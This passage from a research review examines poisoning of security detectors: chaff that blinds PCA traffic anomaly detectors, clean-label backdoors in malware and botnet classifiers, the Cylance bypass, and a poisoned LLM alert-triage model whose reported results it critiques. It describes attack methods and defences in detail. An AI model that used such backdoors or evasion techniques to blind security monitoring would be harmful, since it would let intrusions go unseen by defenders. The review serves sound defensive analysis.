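Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that the detector's designers assumed it would train on traffic free of attacks. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested what happens when this assumption fails. Their attacker plans to flood a victim through the backbone and controls one of the points where traffic enters. During the training week, the attacker sends extra traffic, which the researchers call chaff, along the route of the planned flood.

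On clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by about 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase in traffic raised the miss rate to 24%. The thesis gives 28% for a similar attack at the 10% level. These attackers could see how busy their own entry link was. An attacker who added chaff blindly did less damage. A hypothetical attacker who knew the present and future traffic on every link raised the miss rate to 38%. With about 30% chaff, that attacker raised it above 90%, but Nelson thinks an operator would probably notice that much extra traffic.

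The 10% is relative to traffic along one route, so it is a much smaller share of traffic on the whole network. It is also not a poisoning rate in the usual sense, because the attacker makes many of the week's 2,016 genuine measurements somewhat larger instead of adding false examples to the training set.

Changing the alarm threshold would not have fixed the detector. With a lower threshold, it catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, and at 20% chaff this trade-off was close to that of random guessing. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that treating more than four directions as normal did not protect the detector from poisoning.

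The researchers measured the miss rate by simulating a flood on each of the 144 routes in every five-minute slot of the test week, about 290,000 floods in all. Every flood was the same size, regardless of the route's normal traffic. The rates are averages over single slots, and the detector would have twelve chances to catch an hour-long flood, so a 28% miss rate does not mean that 28% of hour-long attacks would go unnoticed.

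The 4% baseline makes the detector look better than it usually would, because the researchers chose the two weeks of data on which it performed best. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had already found, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, that the method was difficult to tune in practice, even without an attacker. Even on clean Abilene data, an attacker could have flooded the routes between Chicago and Los Angeles with little risk of detection, because those routes were so close to the directions the detector treated as normal. Poisoning made the other routes vulnerable too.

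### Poisoning over several weeks

The researchers assumed that the detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding any time slots it had flagged. A sudden 10% rise in traffic might attract attention, and the detector might flag some of the chaff. An attacker with more time can start with a little chaff and add more each week. Each increase is only slightly unusual compared with the traffic the detector last trained on, so most of the chaff stays in the training data. The researchers called this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water.

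In Nelson's simulations, traffic that grew by 5% a week raised the miss rate to 50% in three weeks. Growth of 15% a week raised it to more than 70%. At growth rates of 5% or less, the detector discarded only about 5% of the chaff. At 15%, it discarded much more at first, but after about a month it was discarding just as little.

The group's abstract *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes this as needing much less chaff but moderately more time. But traffic that grows by 5% a week is about 16% higher after three weeks, only slightly less than the immediate rise of about 18% that produced a 50% miss rate in the single-week experiment. The attacker seems to benefit mainly because no single week shows a large change. Comparing each new model with the previous one, as Bursztein recommends for spam filters, might therefore show little. A comparison with a much older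 model could show more, though the legitimate traffic would also have changed.

The multi-week results come from artificial traffic whose overall pattern stayed the same each week. Nelson used it because the real Abilene data changed so much over six months that the detector often performed badly even without poisoning. An attack that works under ideal conditions for the detector may well work under worse ones, but the exact rates would probably differ.

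### ANTIDOTE

PCA is easy to skew because variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme measurements can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. The group's defence, ANTIDOTE, instead looks for the directions with the greatest median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median.

For the numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the median is 10 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the median absolute deviation is 1. If someone changes the 12 to 100, the median absolute deviation is still 1, but the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 40.5. An attacker has to control half of the data to push the median absolute deviation to an arbitrary value.

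ANTIDOTE also uses medians to locate the centre of the data and set the alarm threshold. The drawback is that no efficient exact method exists for finding the best directions, so the researchers adopted PCA-GRID, an existing algorithm that searches a grid of possible angles for a good approximation.

When the attacker could see the load on the entry link, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many attacks as ordinary PCA at each level of chaff. It did slightly worse than PCA on clean data, but was already doing better at 5% chaff. With traffic growing by 2% a week, ANTIDOTE's miss rate was still below 20% after ten weeks, while PCA's had passed 50%. Faster growth helped the attacker for a few weeks but then became less effective, because ANTIDOTE filtered more and more of the chaff out of the next round of training.

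This is a good result for such a small trade-off, although half of a large miss rate can still be large. The tests also used attacks designed for PCA. The all-knowing attacker did the most damage to PCA but the least to ANTIDOTE, probably because the researchers had optimised that attack against PCA. Blind chaff remained about as effective as before. The experiments did not include an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Nelson doubts that any attack could defeat ANTIDOTE completely but lists the worst case as an open question.

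### A ceiling on the attacker's gain

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argue that experiments cannot guarantee security, since a better attack may always turn up. They chose a simpler detector and proved limits on what an attacker could do to it. The detector averages its training points to find a centre, and flags any new point farther from the centre than a fixed radius. It adds the points it accepts to its training data and drops old ones to make room. An attacker can therefore move the centre towards a planned attack by sending points that lie just within the radius on that side.

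If the detector stores n points and the attacker supplies all the traffic, i attack points move the centre by i/n radii. For a detector that stores 1,000 points, moving the centre three radii takes 3,000 attack points. A detector that never dropped old points would be much harder to poison. Its centre would move by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so the same move would take at least 19,000 attack points. But it would adapt more and more slowly to real changes in traffic, which would defeat the purpose of retraining.

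An attacker usually supplies only some of the traffic. Call this share ν. Each attack point pushes the centre outwards by 1/n of a radius. Each ordinary point pulls it back towards its original position, on average by D/n, where D is the distance that the centre has already moved, in radii. The push and the pull balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement cannot exceed

D = ν / (1 − ν)

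however long the attack continues. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and one with 20% can move it by 0.25.

The ceiling protects strongly against attacks that look very different from normal traffic, but weakly against those the detector only just catches. An event 1.5 radii from the original centre passes as normal once the centre has moved by half a radius, and the attacker must supply a third of the traffic to move it that far. For an event at 1.05 radii, the attacker needs less than 5%.

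There is a complication. If the centre moves far enough, the detector starts rejecting ordinary points, which then no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second limit. If the false positive rate rises above a level α, the operator discards the current model and restores a safe one. The ceiling then becomes

D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic and a false positive limit of 1%, this gives 0.063 radii, compared with 0.053 under the simpler formula. Kloft and Laskov report that their bounds were tight in experiments with real web requests and real exploits.

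The proof assumes that the distribution of ordinary traffic stays the same, although operators retrain detectors because it changes. It also requires a clean starting model and a way to restrict the attacker to a known share of the traffic. The limit on false positives is easier to apply in a SOC, since analysts read alarms and can count the false ones.

Similar calculations exist for other detectors. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poisoned samples an attacker would need against three common methods, and checks the estimates on standard test data. An operator can use these estimates of attacker effort to judge the risk, but they do not put an upper limit on what the attacker can gain.

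### Autoencoders in industrial plants

Later detectors often use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the input from that code. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal data well and unusual data badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. Researchers have proposed using such detectors in industrial plants to monitor sensor readings and the states of pumps and valves.

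Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison an anomaly detector. Their attacker controls a sensor and sends false readings to both the detector and the plant's controller. For example, the sensor might report that a full water tank is nearly empty, so that the controller overfills it. Before the attack, the attacker changes the readings gradually so that the detector learns to accept the false value. The attacker knows everything about the model, including when it retrains, but the detector discards any data that raises an alarm.

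With synthetic data, Kravchik and Shabtai could hide only attacks of certain types and sizes. With data from SWaT, a water treatment testbed, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. They suggested that detectors of this kind might be harder to poison than malware or image classifiers. One possible reason is that physical laws tie the sensor readings together, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to fake them plausibly.

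Two years later, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to more datasets and a simulated chemical plant. It reported that poisoning could hide planned attacks without disrupting how the detector treated normal data. In the simulated plant, unlike in recorded data, a controller that receives a false reading adjusts the process, and the adjustment may expose the poisoning or weaken the attack.

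The two papers are compatible. The earlier one showed that two ways of generating poisoned data failed against ten attacks on one testbed, which is useful evidence but much weaker than a proof that no method could succeed. Plants also cannot easily avoid the problem by leaving their detectors unchanged. Kravchik and colleagues cite data collected from one testbed at two times, and conditions had changed so much in between that the old detector was useless.

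### Moved boundaries and backdoors

All these attacks move the detector's general boundary between normal and abnormal. They plant no secret pattern, unlike the backdoors that researchers later built into traffic classifiers. Once poisoned, the Abilene detector is more likely to miss any flood along the chosen route, including one from an unrelated attacker.

The moved boundary is also easier to find than a backdoor. After each retraining, an operator could repeat the researchers' test by simulating floods on all 144 routes and checking whether the detector misses more of them. The operator wouldn't need to know a trigger, because there are few enough routes to test them all.

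The poisoning may also be temporary. If a detector trains only on the previous week's traffic, the chaff drops out of its training data soon after the attacker stops sending it, so the attacker has to attack before the next clean retraining. An attacker who has planted a backdoor in a language model doesn't face that deadline if the backdoor persists through retraining.

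## Backdoors in malware and network traffic classifiers

A malware classifier decides whether a file is harmful, usually before the computer runs it, and it processes far too many files for anyone to check. For most of these classifiers, software first turns the file into a fixed list of numbers called features, such as its size or how many sections it has. The classifier receives only these numbers, whereas a language model would read the file directly. Many network traffic classifiers work the same way, with features that summarise short stretches of traffic.

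From 2020 onwards, researchers planted backdoors in both malware and network traffic classifiers. Unlike the chaff on the Abilene network, a backdoor helps only an attacker who knows the trigger.

### Open submissions and borrowed labels

Security vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Harmless software is harder to collect than malware because it includes custom programs and many versions of popular ones. Vendors therefore often rely on shared threat feeds, which gather files from many users. For example, any internet user can submit a file to the scanning service VirusTotal (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Jigsaw Puzzle*). There are too many files for specialists to vet by hand.

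The platform runs each submitted file through a pool of antivirus engines and passes on their verdicts, so the person who submits a file does not choose its label. Yang and colleagues used such verdicts to label their research data. They counted an Android app as harmless if no engine flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and they discarded apps flagged by one to three.

An attacker who wants a file to enter the training data as harmless therefore has to submit one that antivirus engines label harmless, and the simplest choice is a file that really is harmless. This is why clean-label poisoning matters so much here. The attacker puts a trigger into harmless programs, submits them and waits for a vendor to train on them. Malware released later with the same trigger should then pass as harmless. Checking the labels with another antivirus engine would not help the vendor, because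 the labels are correct.

Security companies have some reason to take poisoning seriously. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 case that the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS lists as "VirusTotal Poisoning".

### Why marked harmless files move the boundary

Suppose a training set has 300,000 malicious files and 300,000 harmless ones, and an odd combination of properties occurs in 20 of each, so it isn't evidence either way. An attacker then adds the combination to another 6,000 of the harmless files. Now 6,020 harmless files and 20 malicious ones have it, so it looks like strong evidence that a file is harmless, with odds of about 300 to 1. Any model trained to reduce its errors on this data is therefore likely to use it.

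Malware with the trigger still has all its other properties, though. A simple classifier might treat each piece of evidence as independent and multiply the odds. If the trigger divides the odds that a file is malicious by 300, a file whose other properties put those odds at 100 to 1 would look harmless, at 3 to 1. The classifier would still catch a file that started at 1,000 to 1, because the odds would remain about 3 to 1 that it is malicious.

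Real classifiers combine evidence in more complicated ways, but Severi and colleagues describe the same competing effects. The marked files form a dense cluster, and the classifier shifts its boundary between harmless and malicious to fit them. Nearby unmarked files and the features that the attacker does not control counteract this shift. Most unmarked files lie elsewhere, so their labels hardly change.

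Rare words in SpamBayes were easy to poison for a similar reason. Marked files have more influence on the classifier's boundary when fewer ordinary files resemble them, but they also form a more unusual group, which a defender may find more easily.

### Windows, PDF and Android files

Severi and colleagues did their main experiments on EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows file with 2,351 features. The training set had 600,000 labelled files. They attacked two classifiers, a neural network and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.

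They considered several attackers, all of whom knew which features the classifier used. The strongest had full access to the model and training data, and could set features to any value found in harmless files. Others had only a fifth of the training data, had to design the trigger on a substitute model, or could query the target model but not look inside it. The most realistic attackers also had to produce real files that still worked.

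The researchers counted only malware that an untampered classifier would catch, so the share caught before each attack was 100%. Afterwards it was much lower:

| Files | Classifier | Poisoning rate | Did the files have to keep working? | Malware with the trigger still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | LightGBM | 1% | No | under 3% |
| Windows | Neural network | 1% | No | 0.75% |
| Windows | LightGBM | 1% | Yes | 56% |
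| Windows | Neural network | 1% | Yes | 41% |
| PDF | Random forest | 1.5% | Yes | 21% |
| Android | Linear support vector machine | 2% | Yes | 43% |

The strongest attacker could get more than half of the malware past LightGBM at a poisoning rate of 0.25%. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the attack. The attack lost fairly little effectiveness when the attacker did not know the model or most of the data. A trigger designed on the neural network still reduced the share of malware that LightGBM caught by about 82 percentage points.

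Keeping the files working weakened the attack much more. Most of EMBER's features are hashed, meaning the software scrambles properties of the file into numbers that are hard to set deliberately. The attacker could directly control only 17 of the 2,351 features. Under this limit, the paper's table shows LightGBM catching 56% of the malware, compared with under 3% before, although the text describes the attack as only slightly weaker.

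The figures are also not entirely consistent. An attacker who could only query the model and had to keep files working reduced the share of malware caught to 45%, and the paper calls this attacker slightly weaker than one with fuller access. The results suggest that about half of the malware got through at a 1% poisoning rate. The researchers report that at 2%, the attack on LightGBM was about as effective as the unrestricted attack at 1%.

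An attacker under several constraints at once did much worse. This attacker had only a fifth of the data and a substitute model, and had to keep the files working and use a less conspicuous trigger. The attack reduced the share of malware detected by 11 percentage points at a 1% poisoning rate and by 40 at 4%.

To test whether such files were feasible, the researchers tried to add the triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious Windows programs, then ran the modified programs in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing suspicious software. Some programs could not take the trigger, usually because they were already too large. Among those that could, every harmless program kept its harmless label, and 61–66% of the malicious ones still behaved maliciously. Two commercial antivirus engines also left the harmless programs' labels unchanged. The test was small, but clean-label attacks depend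 on harmless programs keeping their labels after the trigger is added.

The PDF results are less reliable because that dataset had only 10,000 files and the attack's success varied a lot between runs at low poisoning rates.

Severi and colleagues also tested three ways of filtering out the 6,000 poisoned files before training. They told the defender that the trigger would involve some of the 32 most important features. With this information, isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, found all 6,000 files for the two more conspicuous kinds of trigger, but it also removed 11,000 to 15,000 harmless files that had not been poisoned. Without the information, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

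The other two filters never found more than 3,825 of the 6,000, and they discarded between 45,000 and 138,000 clean files. Isolation forest found only about 200 when the trigger was designed to resemble ordinary harmless software. But this trigger was much less useful to the attacker, because the two classifiers still caught 83% and 85% of the malware that carried it.

### Network flows

Traffic is harder to poison than files. One training example may summarise every connection a computer made to a certain port within 30 seconds, and an attacker can only add connections, not remove them. Changing one feature also tends to change others.

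Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, planted backdoors in classifiers that detect botnets, which are networks of infected computers under an attacker's control. They used recorded traffic from a university, including traffic from a botnet called Neris. The poisoning attacker could tamper only with harmless traffic and could not change its labels.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a classifier built from decision trees labeled up to 70% of the botnet traffic with the trigger as harmless. At 1%, this rose to 95%. The 70% came from the most successful trigger design. When some of the same researchers repeated the attack for their 2024 paper, the average across two designs was 51%. A neural network was somewhat more resistant. Performance on clean traffic fell only slightly.

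The number of examples in a 0.1% rate depends on the size of the dataset. In one of the study's smaller datasets, it would have been a single example, so the researchers also tested higher rates there.

An isolation forest trained on clean traffic was almost useless for finding the poisoned examples. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, never exceeded 0.02 out of 1.

The attack was much less effective when the classifier used features learned by an autoencoder. At a 1% poisoning rate, 6.6% of the botnet traffic with the trigger got through, and at a 10% rate, 63% did. The autoencoder had learned to reconstruct traffic in general, so it may have lost some of the trigger when it compressed the input. But this experiment also grouped the connections differently, in blocks of 100, so the learned features may not explain the whole difference.

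More recently, Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *PCAP-Backdoor*, moved the tampering to an earlier stage, where the attacker changes raw network packets before any software computes features from them. The attacker knows only which features the classifier uses, and nothing else about the model. They report that poisoning 1% or less of the training data was enough to implant a backdoor in classifiers of traffic from industrial and household devices, even when the attacker controlled only one device. An attacker can therefore implant a backdoor without access to the software that computes the features.

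### Jigsaw Puzzle

The backdoors in the 2020 study were meant to protect any malware that carried the trigger. Yang and colleagues observed that a malware author has little reason to protect anyone else's malware. Their attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, creates a backdoor that works only when the trigger appears with traits shared by the malware author's own samples. Other malware with the same trigger should still be caught.

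The test covered about 150,000 Android apps, including malware from 400 families. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 100 apps. Across ten families, the trigger hid 74–98% of the malware in the family it was meant to protect. It also hid 9–66% of the other malware it was added to, so its selectivity ranged from good to poor depending on the family, and was worst where the attacker's malware closely resembled other malware.

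For three of the families, the researchers also built triggers from real program code. These triggers hid 79–93% of the intended malware and 4–42% of the rest.

Adding older, correctly labelled samples of the attacker's malware to the training data helped only a little against this attack. With two-thirds of the family's samples in the training set, correctly labelled and without the trigger, the attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time.

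Yang and colleagues then tried several published defences. The best was MNTD, which trains one classifier to recognise whether another has a backdoor. To train this detector, the researchers first had to train 2,304 clean models and 2,304 with random backdoors. They measured detection by the AUC, which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, and is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

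MNTD scored 0.92 against the least conspicuous attack from the 2020 study, but between 0.51 and 0.57 against Jigsaw Puzzle. Giving MNTD the exact features the Jigsaw Puzzle attacker could use did not improve its score. The comparison between the two attacks is somewhat unfair because the older attack's poisoning rate was 4% and Jigsaw Puzzle's was at most 0.2%. A better comparison is with an ordinary, unselective backdoor in the same Android classifier, against which MNTD scored 0.96. This suggests that selectivity made the backdoor harder to detect.

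Another defence, STRIP, examines individual inputs instead of the model. It mixes each input with many clean ones and checks whether the label stays suspiciously constant. At a setting that wrongly rejected 15% of clean inputs, it missed 34% of inputs with the ordinary trigger and about 90% of inputs with the Jigsaw Puzzle trigger. In a batch with 9,900 harmless alerts, that rejection rate would produce roughly 1,500 false alarms, which few security teams would accept even if STRIP detected triggers reliably.

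Selective backdoors make it harder to confirm a suspected trigger by testing it. A tester who added the actual trigger to varied malware samples might see most of them correctly flagged and conclude that the pattern was harmless.

### The 2024 clustering defence

Several earlier defences assume that the defender has a set of data known to be clean. In security, that means paying experts to examine files or traffic. In 2024, Severi, Boboila and colleagues tested one such defence, which makes a neural network forget its task and then retrains it on clean data. It failed when the clean data was 1% of the size of the training set. With 5%, it cut the attack's success rate from about 65% to 30%.

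Defences with mathematical guarantees avoid the arms race with attackers, but the guarantees are weak. One defence that the researchers cite trains 250 separate models, each on a different part of the data. On a standard set of images, it could guarantee that half of its verdicts would stay the same if an attacker added or removed at most nine training examples.

The group's own defence needs no clean data. It assumes that the poisoned examples in a clean-label attack are all labelled harmless and resemble one another.

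1. Rank the features by importance and keep only the top few (4 for network traffic and 16 for malware).
2. Group the harmless examples into clusters according to those features. There may be hundreds of clusters.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malicious examples.
4. Measure the model's errors on each remaining cluster, add the clusters with the smallest errors to the training set, and retrain.
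5. Repeat until the training set includes 80% of the clusters, then treat the rest as suspicious.

A model trained without the poison should make large errors on the poisoned clusters, so they come last. The defender can then discard the suspicious clusters or "patch" them by replacing their most important features with values from examples that seem clean. The table shows the share of malicious inputs with the trigger that were classified as harmless.

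| Data | Poisoning rate | No defence | Clusters discarded | Clusters patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 0.1% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Network traffic | 0.5% | 86% | 6% | 11% |
| Network traffic | 1% | 88% | 0% | 10% |
| Network traffic | 5% | 80% | 0% | 11% |
| Malware | 0.5% | 25% | 6% | 26% |
| Malware | 1% | 34% | 7% | 25% |
| Malware | 2% | 59% | 21% | 68% |

Discarding clusters worked well on network traffic and reasonably well on malware. Patching worked acceptably on traffic but failed on malware, where the attack was sometimes more successful than with no defence. The malware figures come from only two runs for each of two kinds of attack, so the differences between neighbouring rows may be mostly due to chance.

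The drawback of discarding clusters is that it also removes unusual but genuine harmless examples. On malware, discarding gave a false positive rate of about 2.1%, compared with 1.65% for patching. In a batch with 9,900 harmless alerts, that would mean about 40 more false alarms. On network traffic, the F1 score for detecting the botnet ranged from 86% to 97% after discarding, compared with 96% for an untampered classifier in the 2023 study.

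The group also tested a version that looks for clusters on which the model's errors drop unusually sharply once it trains on them. When it discarded the clusters it flagged, this version reduced the success of the inconspicuous malware trigger from 49% to 1.5% at a 4% poisoning rate. That is a clear improvement on the 2020 filters, which had mostly missed this trigger. On network traffic, though, the attack's success rate stayed relatively high.

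Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the defence could accept a lower success rate for a better chance of going unnoticed. They did not test such an adaptive attacker, or Jigsaw Puzzle, whose poisoning rate was a fifth of the lowest in their malware experiments.

### The trigger nobody planted

In July 2019, two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber found that they could get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry, by adding text from an unrelated program to the malicious file. The text did not change what the malware did. The product's neural network counted the text as evidence that the file was safe, and this evidence outweighed everything else in the file.

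Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that its method of adding text to malicious files worked on 340 of 384 files (88.54%). Cylance's product scored files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless), and the added text raised one well-known hacking tool's score from −852 to 999.

BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that it was universal, describing it as a technique that bypassed one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the success rate in the company's own tests as 50%, and comments that the attacker would need little effort either way. Even at 50%, the bypass was a serious failure for a product meant to stop malware before it runs.

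The company announced a fix within three days. It added checks for manipulated features, adjusted the model so that no feature would count for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. In September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the method still worked on the home edition and that it could not verify the fix for businesses. CERT expected the fix to stop the published text from working but thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed similar attacks.

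According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the two researchers did not warn the company first because they did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. One of them, Adi Ashkenazy, said a proper fix would require choosing different features and retraining the model.

Neither side reported any tampering with the training data. Skylight Cyber guessed that the company had retrained the model to stop false alarms about the unrelated program. If so, a legitimate correction had much the same effect on the model as a cluster of poisoned files would have had. This explanation is speculative because outsiders could not see how the company had trained the model.

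In the Berkeley taxonomy, this was an exploratory attack, like prompt injection. It did not alter the model's training, so a search of the training data would find no tampering, and there would be no tampered model to replace with a clean copy.

Ashkenazy said that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week in total. The researchers did not have to add any files to the training data, but they had the product on their own computer, where they could study it and test as many files as they liked. An outsider would find that harder with a triage model that runs only inside a SOC.

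### From features to raw text

These experiments tested feature-based models, and some of their lessons should apply to language models better than others. The exposure through training data probably carries over well. Outsiders write some of the text in alerts, so they can influence the training data of a triage model that learns from old alerts, even without changing any labels. The basic mechanism should carry over too, since a language model also learns to rely on patterns that repeatedly appear with one label.

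The poisoning rates do not carry over to language models. They differed widely even among the feature-based classifiers, and a language model has already had a great deal of training before it is trained for triage. The autoencoder result also suggests that a model that learns its own representation of the input may respond quite differently to the same trigger.

Raw text may make the attack easier, because a language model can respond to any string that reaches it. The Windows attack lost much of its strength because the attacker could set so few features directly. Detection rules and logging software record only part of what the intruder did, however, and they may cut off or rewrite the trigger before the model reads it.

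The defences would need more adaptation than the attacks. The 2024 method starts from a ranked list of features, which plain text does not have, and it retrains the model about sixteen times. Severi and colleagues note that this is practical because security models tend to be small. MNTD requires training thousands of comparison models, which would take far more compute for a large language model, so tools for inspecting these models generally have to use other methods.

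The Cylance case may be the most relevant to a silent classifier because it required no access to training. A language model can also pick up accidental associations from its data, and one of them could make it dismiss real attacks. A SOC that discovers such a blind spot therefore can't assume that somebody poisoned the model.

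## A poisoned language model that sorts security alerts

In November 2025, Karlsen and Eilertsen tested whether someone could poison a language model that triages alerts so that it misses chosen threats. They fine-tuned two models on alerts that included some false labels, and both models then dismissed every malicious alert from one chosen user. Karlsen and Eilertsen call this "a perfect, reliable backdoor". Their figures are consistent with that description, but they are at least as consistent with the poisoned models labeling every alert harmless, whichever user it concerns.

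### A model with a better benchmark score

Karlsen and Eilertsen imagine a security team that protects critical infrastructure. Because of rules about where its data can go, the team does most of its monitoring on its own machines. A language model running locally decides which alerts look real, and only those go to the team's better-equipped cloud systems. The team tests the model for a few months and finds that it reduces thousands of alerts to a few hundred while missing almost no real attacks.

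The team then switches to a fine-tuned version of the same model that scores higher on a security benchmark. Unknown to the team, an attacker has trained the new version to dismiss alerts about one user. Alerts set off by an intruder working from that user's account now never reach the cloud systems.

Most of this is plausible. The attacker needs no access to the team's network or data, and fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than training a new one. It is also believable that the team would spend months checking the first model on its own alerts but choose the second by its benchmark score. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, the main security benchmarks cover areas such as question answering, coding and prompt injection, and none directly measures triage accuracy on real alerts.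 The team might therefore have learned very little about triage from a better score, even if nobody had tampered with the model.

The experiment covers only part of this scenario. Karlsen and Eilertsen poisoned the models and tested them on held-out alerts of the same kind as the training data, in place of the benchmark.

### One hundred mislabelled alerts

The alerts were synthetic and imitated those that security software raises when it detects a suspicious program running. Each had a user's name, a short text naming the program, and a label. The basic dataset had 850 harmless alerts and 150 malicious ones. A second set had 200 malicious alerts, all from the chosen user and falsely labelled harmless. Karlsen and Eilertsen added half of these to the basic dataset, for a total of 1,100 alerts, and kept the other half to test the backdoor.

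The attack used false labels, unlike clean-label poisoning, but nobody else could spot them because in the scenario only the attacker has the training data. The trigger is unusual because it is a name that appears in ordinary alerts. The attacker doesn't have to insert a strange string into the logs, but does have to act through the matching account.

The two models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. Both are small by current standards, with about 8 billion and 4 billion weights. Karlsen and Eilertsen in effect turned each model into an ordinary classifier. They replaced its output layer with one that could give only two answers, benign or malicious, and during training they corrected the model only on that answer.

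They compared three versions of each model: one with no fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on correctly labelled alerts, and one fine-tuned on the poisoned set.

| Model | Version | Accuracy on the validation set | Chosen user's malicious alerts labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untuned | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cleanly tuned | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
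| Qwen3 4B | Untuned | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Cleanly tuned | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen emphasise that the poisoned models were about 4.5 times as accurate as the untuned ones, so a team might well adopt them. But that improvement was easy to achieve because the untuned models did far worse than a coin toss. A team that also had a cleanly tuned Llama would have seen that the poisoned one was 13 percentage points less accurate. By comparison, the backdoors in Windows malware classifiers lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points on average.

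### Two scores that add up to 100%

Both poisoned models scored 82.7%, and the untuned Qwen model scored 17.3%. These two figures add up to exactly 100%.

If one program labels every alert harmless and another labels every alert malicious, exactly one of them is right about each alert, so their accuracy scores on the same test set add up to 100%. If the scores here arose this way, 17.3% of the validation alerts were malicious, which is close to the 15% in the basic dataset.

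The last column of the table is also consistent with this. The untuned Qwen model labelled none of the chosen user's malicious alerts harmless, and the poisoned models labelled all of them harmless. The simplest explanation is that untuned Qwen labelled everything malicious and both poisoned models labelled everything harmless. This is an inference from the published scores, and Karlsen and Eilertsen do not discuss it. Recall on malicious alerts from other users would settle the question, but they do not report it.

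Suppose that each fine-tuned model missed malicious alerts from other users as often as those from the chosen user, and never raised a false alarm. If 17.3% of the alerts were malicious, the clean Llama model, which missed 20% of them, would score 1 − (0.20 × 0.173), or 96.5%. The clean Qwen model would score 87.7%, and the poisoned models 82.7%. The clean Llama model actually scored 96%, the clean Qwen model 86%, and the poisoned models 82.7%. The estimates for all four models are therefore within two percentage points of the real scores, even though they assume that no model treated the chosen user differently from anyone else.

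This would also explain the clean Qwen model's 71% error rate. Karlsen and Eilertsen infer from it that the model had an inherent difficulty with the chosen user's alerts. It seems more likely that the model was poor at recognising malicious alerts in general, since it scored only 3.3 points more than a program that labels everything harmless. Either way, poisoning can't account for much of Qwen's failure on the chosen user's alerts, because the clean version already missed most of them.

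Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model with a targeted backdoor from one that dismisses every alert. In a validation set of 150 alerts, 26 of them malicious, a model that labels everything harmless gets 124 right, or 82.7%. A model with a targeted backdoor might catch 20 of the 26 malicious alerts from other users and wrongly flag 20 of the 124 harmless ones. It would also get 124 right, but its recall would be 77% instead of zero.

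A validation set of 150 alerts would reproduce every accuracy figure in the table, but the paper describes a nine-to-one split between training and test data, which would leave 100 test alerts, or 110 from the poisoned set. No whole number of correct answers out of 100 gives 17.3%, and none out of 110 gives 18.0%. The two untuned models may have been tested on different sets, or the split may not have been quite as described.

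There is a reasonable objection to the inference, which is that the poisoned training data should not have taught a model to call every suspicious program harmless. Of the 250 malicious alerts in the data, 150 still had the correct label, so even a model that ignored the users' names would have been trained on suspicious programs labelled malicious 60% of the time. If both models did call them all harmless, something probably went wrong in training. That is possible, because 86% of the alerts in the poisoned set were labelled harmless, and a model can do fairly well on such data by always giving the more common answer. Otherwise, two different models with working backdoors happened to get the same score, and that score happened to mirror an untuned model's. This coincidence is possible but seems less likely.

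A targeted backdoor would leave the number of escalated alerts about the same. If the model instead dismissed every alert, the team would go from seeing its usual few hundred to seeing none, and somebody would almost certainly notice within days.

The experiment has other limits. The 100 mislabelled alerts made up about 9% of the poisoned set, whereas 0.1% was enough to affect some network traffic classifiers. The count may matter more than the share, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow. Karlsen and Eilertsen did not test smaller numbers of mislabelled alerts. They also gave every alert the same structure to isolate the effect of the poisoning, and they acknowledge that real logs are far more varied. They report each result as a single score, without showing how much it would vary if they retrained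 the models.

### What would show a targeted backdoor

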